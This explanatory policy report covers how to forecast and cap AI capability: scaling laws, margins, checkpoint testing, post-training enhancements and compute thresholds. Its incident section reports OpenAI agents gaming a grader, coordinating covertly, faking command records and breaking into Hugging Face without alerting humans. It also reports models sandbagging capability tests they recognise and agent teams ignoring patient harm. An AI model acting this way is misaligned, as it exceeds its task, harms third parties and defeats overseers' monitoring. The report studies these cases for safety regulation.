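Whichever hazard sets the limit, a developer who wants to obey a cap on training has to estimate, before training a model, what it will be able to do. If the developer learns only by testing the finished model that it exceeds the cap, the cap has already failed, because people could steal or misuse the model. The developer could delete the weights, but would have a strong reason not to after paying for a huge training run.

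OpenAI's safety policy defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. The company had suspected that it might, and had delayed parts of its development to strengthen protections, but confirmed the suspicion by testing a model that already existed. In one test, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. To comply with a training cap set below the Critical level, OpenAI would have had to predict before training began that Astra would reach that level.

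### From model size to loss

Most forecasts start with pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Some researchers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

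A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of a training run. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the standard version in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + a/N<sup>α</sup> + b/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited N and D, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers train many small models, find the values of E, a, b, α and β that best fit the results, and put the N and D of the planned large model into the formula to predict its loss. If α is 0.3, for example, doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about 19%.

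The fitted values hold only for one training method and one kind of data. Developers keep improving both. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data had raised capability at equal compute more than better model designs had.

### From loss to test scores

A safety standard concerns what a model can do, so forecasters have to predict its performance on tasks, not only its loss. In the two-stage method, they predict the loss and then convert it to a task score using a curve fitted to earlier models. In the direct method, they fit a curve from compute to score without predicting the loss.

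Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared the two using 130 training experiments at Apple. Their direct formula is

−ln(Q) = k/F<sup>α</sup>

In the formula, Q is the share of answers a model gets right, F is its training compute in FLOP, and k and α differ by test. The study adjusted multiple-choice scores for guessing, then fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve tests, the predictions missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The smallest error was 0.5 points, on a set of science questions, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In a comparison of methods, direct forecasts missed by about 1.5 points. Two-stage forecasts missed by more than 4 because errors in the first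 stage carried over into the second.

#### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer has tested two small models on a maths benchmark like GSM8K and plans to train a third with five times the compute of the second.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score Q | −ln(Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 20% (measured) | 1.609 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 40% (measured) | 0.916 |
| 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 59% (forecast) | 0.522 |

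Between the first two models, compute rose fivefold and −ln(Q) fell to 0.569 of its earlier value. Under the direct formula, another fivefold increase has the same effect:

0.916 × 0.569 ≈ 0.522, so Q = e<sup>−0.522</sup> ≈ 0.59

An error of 5.6 points either way gives a range of 54% to 65%. But 5.6 points was the average size of the errors, and many forecasts would miss by more. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that covers 95% of them is about 2.5 times as wide, from 46% to 73%. This wider range is rough, because Krajewski and colleagues don't calculate one and a real developer would fit many more than two models.

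### Forecasts from existing models

A regulator that has no training runs of its own to extrapolate from can use observational scaling laws, which draw on models that other people have already built. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method by Ruan and colleagues, who combined the test scores of public models into an underlying scale of capability. This works because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A forecaster can then relate the scale to compute and to performance on a new task.

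*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the best models do with a given amount of compute. It uses results for about 7,000 models to calculate, for each level of compute, the score that 98% of models do not exceed. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, this score was 54% on a set of hard maths problems. An upper boundary like this suits a cap better than an average does, because a cap has to hold for the developer who gets the most out of its compute.

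To see whether the boundary held over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of what they expected, but in maths, newer models kept exceeding it. The check also covered only amounts of compute that the older models had already used. It is therefore good evidence that the boundary holds for models of a familiar size, but not that it holds for models larger than any before, which are the ones a cap on frontier training needs to forecast.

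### How often the forecasts work

Krajewski and colleagues' small errors came from twelve popular tests, and regular improvement was less common in a wider set of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, or got worse as the loss improved. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better. One common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one project and a clean one in another that used slightly different methods.

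Lourie and colleagues relied on data from just two projects and expect that better techniques may overcome some of these problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) has since described a forecaster that replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of open models. The paper reports that the forecaster's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

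Developers can therefore forecast many ordinary test scores to within a few points if the new model is not much larger than the old ones and is built the same way. A cap requires forecasts of dangerous skills in models that may be much larger and built differently. Krajewski and colleagues also forecast only the results of pre-training, and warn that later training can change them. Zhang and colleagues found that on tests of knowledge, base models (models straight out of pre-training) already score close to what developers reach after post-training, but in maths and in following instructions they score far below it.

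### What became of "emergent" abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. They called these abilities emergent. If dangerous skills appeared this way, tests on small models would give no warning. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its reliability on each step rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score goes from almost nothing to about a third:

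0.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.001 and 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35

The dispute has since narrowed to which tasks show a jump only because of how they are scored. Lourie and colleagues conclude from later work that a different score sometimes removes the jump, while other abilities remain "stubbornly emergent". Krajewski and colleagues found that their forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. When fitting their formula, they also left out results less than 5 points above chance because these were too noisy to help. So forecasters can usually predict how a skill will improve once models have begun to show it, but they have little evidence to use before then.

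Schaeffer's explanation is only partly reassuring for a cap. A cyberattack often needs every step to work, so complete attacks, and the danger they pose, can rise suddenly even if the model improves smoothly at each step. The explanation does imply that testers can address this by scoring each step separately and forecasting those scores.

### The break in trend in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki suggested common limits that no company would cross until it could understand and monitor AI well enough, which amounts to a capability cap measured mainly by loss.

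METR then fitted trend lines to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old trend for nine months from February would have expected a fall of

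0.022 × 0.75 ≈ 0.02

while the new trend gives

0.156 × 0.75 ≈ 0.12

The difference of 0.10 is larger than the gap in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI puts their losses at about 0.99 and 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

People disagree about what caused the fast trend. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the trend may not last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The post casts doubt on this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens is unlikely to explain a break in 2026, because that change came with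 GPT-4o in 2024.

The trend that broke tracked progress over time, and such trends are a cruder tool than scaling laws. OpenAI knew each model's size, data and training method in advance and may have predicted every one of these losses well. An outsider who had heard about the backlog of research could have expected some jump but would have struggled to estimate its size. A chart of past releases can be off by several years' worth of progress, so a regulator who has to approve training runs needs the developer's plans and small-scale results.

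#### What loss leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of loss would miss much of recent models' capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had roughly equal losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pre-training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived.

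In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf and published its own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but sees a drawback in using it to set a limit, because it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. A developer held to a loss limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

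There is also no agreed table of which skills appear at which loss. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which skills would appear where on OpenAI's curve. OpenAI reports groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model with a loss of about 0.76, and expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. An assessor would need to know what those capabilities are to compare them with a certifiable level.

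### A jump in hacking skill

Dangerous skills can arrive quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found when it tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is the institute's hardest cyber range. Staff spent five months designing, building and securing it, and unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weak path for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run.

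Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start, so the result overstates what a customer could do with them. These conditions probably don't explain the whole jump, though. The security company Irregular also compared the two generations. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited but GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify.

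Earlier models had all scored zero on Zero Energy, so nobody could have predicted this result by extrapolating from their scores. Measuring how far each model got into the network might have given some warning. There were also other reasons to expect progress. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, and OpenAI suspected before its final assessment that Astra might reach the Critical level. But these signs weren't enough to predict that AISI's hardest test would be solved the first time AISI tried the new models on it.

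### A margin for forecast error

A developer whose central forecast sits exactly at the certifiable level will exceed it about half the time. The cap on training therefore has to apply to the forecast plus a margin:

Ĉ + m ≤ A(t)

Ĉ is the forecast capability, and m is a margin large enough to cover the forecast error at a chosen level of confidence. The developer needs a further margin for capability that people add after certification.

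In the worked example, suppose assurance methods can certify only models that score up to 65% on the maths test. The central forecast of 59% is below that, but the top of the 95% band is 73%. To lower the top of the band to 65%, the developer has to aim for a score of about 51%. By the same formula, a model reaches 51% with about 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, so the uncertainty limits the developer to half of the planned compute. A more precise forecast would let the developer train a larger model under the same cap.

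It is harder to choose m for a frontier model. The natural method is to look at how far past forecasts missed, but anyone who had done this with the loss trend of 2022 to 2025 would have chosen far too small a margin for 2026. The number of hazards matters too. If a developer forecasts ten dangerous skills separately, with a 2.5% chance that each one exceeds its band and with independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is

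1 − 0.975<sup>10</sup> ≈ 22%

Developers can reduce the margin by taking smaller steps, since a forecast is more reliable when the next model closely resembles the last one. They can also choose better measures. A margin in percentage points is little use when a score goes from zero to 100% between one model and the next, as on Zero Energy, so the forecast has to use a measure that rises more gradually.

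### Testing during training

A developer that doesn't trust its forecast can check it during training. It saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at set intervals, tests each one for dangerous skills, and stops training if the results come too close to the limit. Each forecast then only has to cover the training up to the next checkpoint. In the worked example, if the forecast was right, the model would score about 51% when tested at half the planned compute, and the developer would have to allow for roughly 8 more points by the end.

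OpenAI has shown that a company can interrupt frontier training. It paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. A company may find it harder to stop an expensive run over a worrying test score, without an incident like this to prompt it.

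A checkpoint is also a poor guide to the finished model's capabilities. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pre-training, which improves the model, so an unfinished model tends to score lower than a finished one trained with the same compute. Post-training then adds much of the model's reasoning ability. To estimate what each checkpoint could become, testers would have to give it a good share of that post-training, at considerable cost. They would also have to keep testing throughout reinforcement learning, when capability can rise while pre-training loss stays the same.

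Thorough tests take time as well. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted almost two days, so the developer either pauses training for each round of tests or lets the model keep improving before the results arrive. Quicker automated tests stop being informative once a model gets everything right, as Astra did on one public test of writing exploits.

Later checkpoints may also recognise whether a test measures alignment or capability. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, who used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test's setting looked fake. A misaligned model with this skill could behave well on the alignment tests and deliberately fail the capability tests, so the developer would let training continue.

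Even a perfect test can show that a model exceeds the cap only after the checkpoint exists. A developer that relies on such tests therefore needs, from the start of the training run, security strong enough for a model above the cap.

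## Capability added after certification

A model that stays below the cap throughout training can exceed it later. Testers certify a model with particular instructions, tools and limits on computing power. Other people may then train it further, give it better instructions, more tools or more computation per answer, or run thousands of copies together. Each can raise capability without another large training run.

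Some of the extra capability may already have been present during the tests. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers get from a model and the best performance anyone could get from it. A safety case has to allow for this gap as well as for tools and methods that people invent after the tests.

### Measuring gains in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put different enhancements on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement:

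CEG = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score. They applied this to published results for five kinds of enhancement:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
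| Prompting: asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Agent software: copies of the model divide up a task and keep notes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing answers: a second model picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Better data: fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

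Most of the gains they could estimate were between 5 and 30, though many of these were lower bounds and a few were far higher. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and somebody then adds an enhancement in this range:

5 × 10<sup>25</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 30 × 10<sup>25</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

On the tasks the enhancement helps with, the model now performs like one trained with between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If assurance methods can certify only models trained with up to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, any gain above tenfold takes the model past the limit. On other tasks it may be no better than before. A calculator, for example, doesn't help a model write essays.

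Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They couldn't say how large the combined gain from several enhancements would be, or whether the gains grow with model size. Their figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to the size of today's gains.

### Reasoning time and agent software

In 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated the resulting gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). It fitted a curve from training compute to test scores for OpenAI's older models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match the reasoning model o1. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about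 9 times as much. Across several tests and models, the gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. In Anthropic's models, the extra training and the longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

Anyone who pays for more tokens can increase the share of a model's capability that comes from longer thinking. AISI measured this effect on hacking tasks by varying an agent's token limit. It used the agent's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the agent has an 80% chance of completing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from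 the larger budget than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget may understate each new model's capability by more than the last one's.

This doesn't require a skilled user. AISI found that using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance on two simulated networks by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical knowledge. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

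Longer thinking doesn't help with everything. In AISI's tests on health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *GIM* (2026) found that raising models' thinking level from medium to high improved logical reasoning about twice as much as knowledge of the world. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. This is a problem for a cap on hacking skill, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

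Agent software also affects what a model can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same questions with three kinds of agent software. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of software changed accuracy on the harder questions by up to 28 percentage points, or 14 points when runs affected by a software fault were included. The simplest setup also used different tools from the other two, so the way the software organised the work may not explain the whole difference. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the software.

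A developer who tests only the model may miss capabilities that the software adds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that models trained to do alone what a model of the same size did with the software still did worse than that model. In some cases the software and the model together can do things that the model can't learn to do alone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

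In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour, and the fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

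ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents that received such tasks looked for ways to cheat. All of them could download software from the same internal store, and on 8 July an agent discovered it could leave messages there by creating folders with chosen names. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

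The agents soon worked out how to generate the "flag", a secret code that proves a successful break-in. Submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so hundreds of them tried to fool this grader. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Others asked agents that were almost out of budget to volunteer for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Some volunteers left behind scripts that reported on the grading process after the volunteers had submitted their work and stopped running. A lone agent could not have learned anything this way, because it would have stopped running before the report arrived.

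The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents went there looking for records of other ExploitGym runs or clues about how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day, the same agent found that it could read files on the company's servers by uploading a malicious dataset, and it shared the method. By that afternoon another agent could run its own commands on the servers. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

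Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, then carried on. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The agents sometimes restrained each other, though none vetoed the break-in. When one asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

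About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. METR saw only small trials of this technique, but it can't rule out subtler cases. To get through about 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, told Fortune (*OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) that the AI analysis was often wrong or missed key details. METR could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, so the overall sequence of events is well supported, but METR's counts of the agents' motives are less reliable.

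Part of the problem was the agents' individual dispositions, since they were already looking for ways to cheat before they found one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so better training of each agent might have prevented the attack. But testing one agent in a properly sealed environment would not have shown what about 1,200 agents could do together. To certify such a system, assessors would have to examine the group, including everything its members share.

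### Why a team can act less safely than one agent

Teams can also cause harm when no agent is trying to cheat. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with individual agents on 12 business tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical rules less well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause.

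In one of their tasks, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers chose the data so that no program could do both. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

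With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and at most 5 for two weaker ones. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So neither a model's solo results nor its results in one team task can predict how safely it will act in a different team.

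Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on its own part, and often none of them tested the whole program on patient data. Team agents that noticed missed cases were less likely to fix them than an agent working alone. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

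Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it. The researchers tested only Claude models, so teams of agents built on other companies' models may respond differently.

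The two cases show almost opposite failures. In the sepsis task, agents kept to their assigned parts and ignored harm elsewhere, while in the Hugging Face attack, agents went far beyond their tasks to help the group. Training agents to take more initiative might reduce the first failure but make an attack like that one more likely. A coordinator made the software teams safer because its instructions were about safety, but the coordinators on the message board made the attack more effective.

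### Keeping a certificate valid

A developer can leave a safety margin for later gains. If F is the training compute, g the largest gain expected before the next assessment and F<sub>max</sub> the compute of the most capable unenhanced model that assurance methods can certify, the rule is

F × g ≤ F<sub>max</sub>

If F<sub>max</sub> is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and g is 30, the developer may use only about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is 97% less than it could otherwise have used, before adding any margin for forecast errors. If g is 5, it may use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The limit therefore depends heavily on g, which has to cover enhancements that nobody has invented yet.

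Certifying the whole system reduces the guesswork. The certificate would list the model, its tools, the tokens it may use per task, and the number of copies that may work together. But even five sets of tools, four token limits and three team sizes make 60 combinations. Testing each on 100 tasks, ten times per task, takes 60,000 runs, or about $600,000 at AISI's average of $10 per run. A frontier developer can afford that, but large teams of agents cost much more to run and to study. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse a few days of activity by OpenAI's agents. A realistic test of a thousand agents with hacking skills can also cause the harm it is meant to measure, as the ExploitGym run did.

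The certificate also needs rules for when it lapses. Fine-tuning, a new tool, or a larger budget or team than the one tested could each trigger a new assessment. So could the passage of time, because tokens get cheaper and users find better methods even if the developer changes nothing. If every small update required a full assessment, developers would be testing constantly, so a quick test could identify which updates need one.

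Incidents should also trigger a reassessment, which has to cover more than the fault that caused the incident. OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, according to The Next Web, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and wiped a message board. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day.

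A developer can instead restrict what users may change, by refusing to fine-tune the model for them or by limiting tokens and parallel copies. This makes the product less useful, and users can get around some limits by dividing a task among accounts. The ExploitGym agent that founded the message board similarly passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so the project could continue beyond the first agent's limit.

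### Published weights

All of these remedies except the safety margin require the developer to control the model, which it can no longer do after publishing the weights. People who then fine-tune the model, connect new tools or run more copies don't have to tell the developer, so the developer doesn't know when a new test is due. Even if a test showed that the model now exceeds the cap, the developer couldn't recall it.

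Modifying a model is also cheap. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million and found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, those limits would be $500,000 and $5,000. Many more groups can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model. Fine-tuning can also restore some of the knowledge a developer has removed from a model.

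Hardware still limits what most people can do with published weights. Running hundreds of copies of a large model for days is expensive, so few groups could assemble a team like the one that attacked Hugging Face. But this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and it does little against a state or a large criminal group.

A certificate for a model that stays on the developer's servers can expire after a year, so its margin has to cover only a year of improvements. If the developer publishes the weights, the margin has to cover every improvement made for as long as people use the model. Under the same safety standard, a developer that planned to publish the weights would therefore have to stop at a lower level of capability.

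## Limits on computing power and the effect of better algorithms

Most proposed caps on AI training restrict compute rather than capability, because capability has no agreed unit that officials could check. But as algorithms improve, the same compute produces more capable models, so a limit that matches what assurance methods can certify today will be too high in a few years unless those methods improve just as fast.

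### Why regulators count operations

Unlike a model's capability, its training compute is roughly known in advance, because the developer has to reserve the chips. Once the accounting rules are settled, anyone with the records can count the operations. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but frontier training depends on specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make.

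Analysts estimate the compute for pre-training from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

F ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

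6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

For models that use only part of the network for each token, N counts only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, so a rule has to specify whether that compute counts, and whether to include the compute of a larger model that generated some of the training data.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

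The European Union, California and New York all have laws with compute thresholds. Aguirre proposes limits for any jurisdiction that hosts AI systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a stricter proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to enforce the limits.

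| Rule | Threshold | Effect above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Duties, including testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Duties, including safety disclosures and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Similar duties |
| Aguirre's reporting rule | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second in use | Duty to report compute |
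| Aguirre's limit | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second in use | Prohibition |
| MIRI authors' monitored range | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| MIRI authors' limit | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibition |

The thresholds in the three laws only trigger duties, and a developer that meets those duties may train a model of any size. Only the two proposals contain a cap, and their limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Some published models already exceed it, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Aguirre intends the higher limit mainly to prevent superintelligence, and relies on liability and licensing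 to manage systems below it.

Aguirre's limit on running speed would still permit very large teams of agents. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If each of the 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face attack had used a trillion parameters per token and produced 100 tokens a second, together they would have needed

1,200 × 100 × 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 2.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second

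That is about a four-hundredth of the limit, and too little even to trigger the reporting rule.

### How a fixed limit erodes

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months. After t months, one operation achieves as much as 2<sup>t/8</sup> operations did at the start. Over two years the gain is

2<sup>24/8</sup> = 8

After two years, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP admits a model that would once have taken 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to cut the limit to

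10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Better algorithms weaken even the strictest proposal in this way. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and was trained with four times the computing power that the MIRI authors' limit allows. At the same rate of progress, the computing power needed to match it would halve twice in 16 months, so developers could have matched it within the limit by around May 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their threshold will become more capable, potentially by a lot.

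Better algorithms also weaken computing-power thresholds that trigger duties, because increasingly capable models fall below them. Cheaper chips, however, bring more developers under those duties, because more of them can afford to cross a fixed threshold.

### How fast algorithms improve

The 8-month figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated a halving time of 5 to 14 months, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow 3 to 28 times as much effective compute after two years. In total, they estimated that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient. But developers adopted better algorithms while also using more compute, which makes the contribution of each hard to separate using past models.

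In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. To estimate how much extra compute raises capability, they used three families of Llama models, each built with the same methods at several sizes. They attributed the rest of the progress among frontier models to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from no fall to a 50-fold fall. One Llama family implied a fall of about 20-fold a year, while the other two implied 4-fold and 5-fold.

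The same study estimates that frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 points a year on its scale, and that better algorithms would still add about 0.3 points a year if developers stopped increasing training compute. Freezing training compute would therefore remove a little less than half of the yearly progress, though the 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

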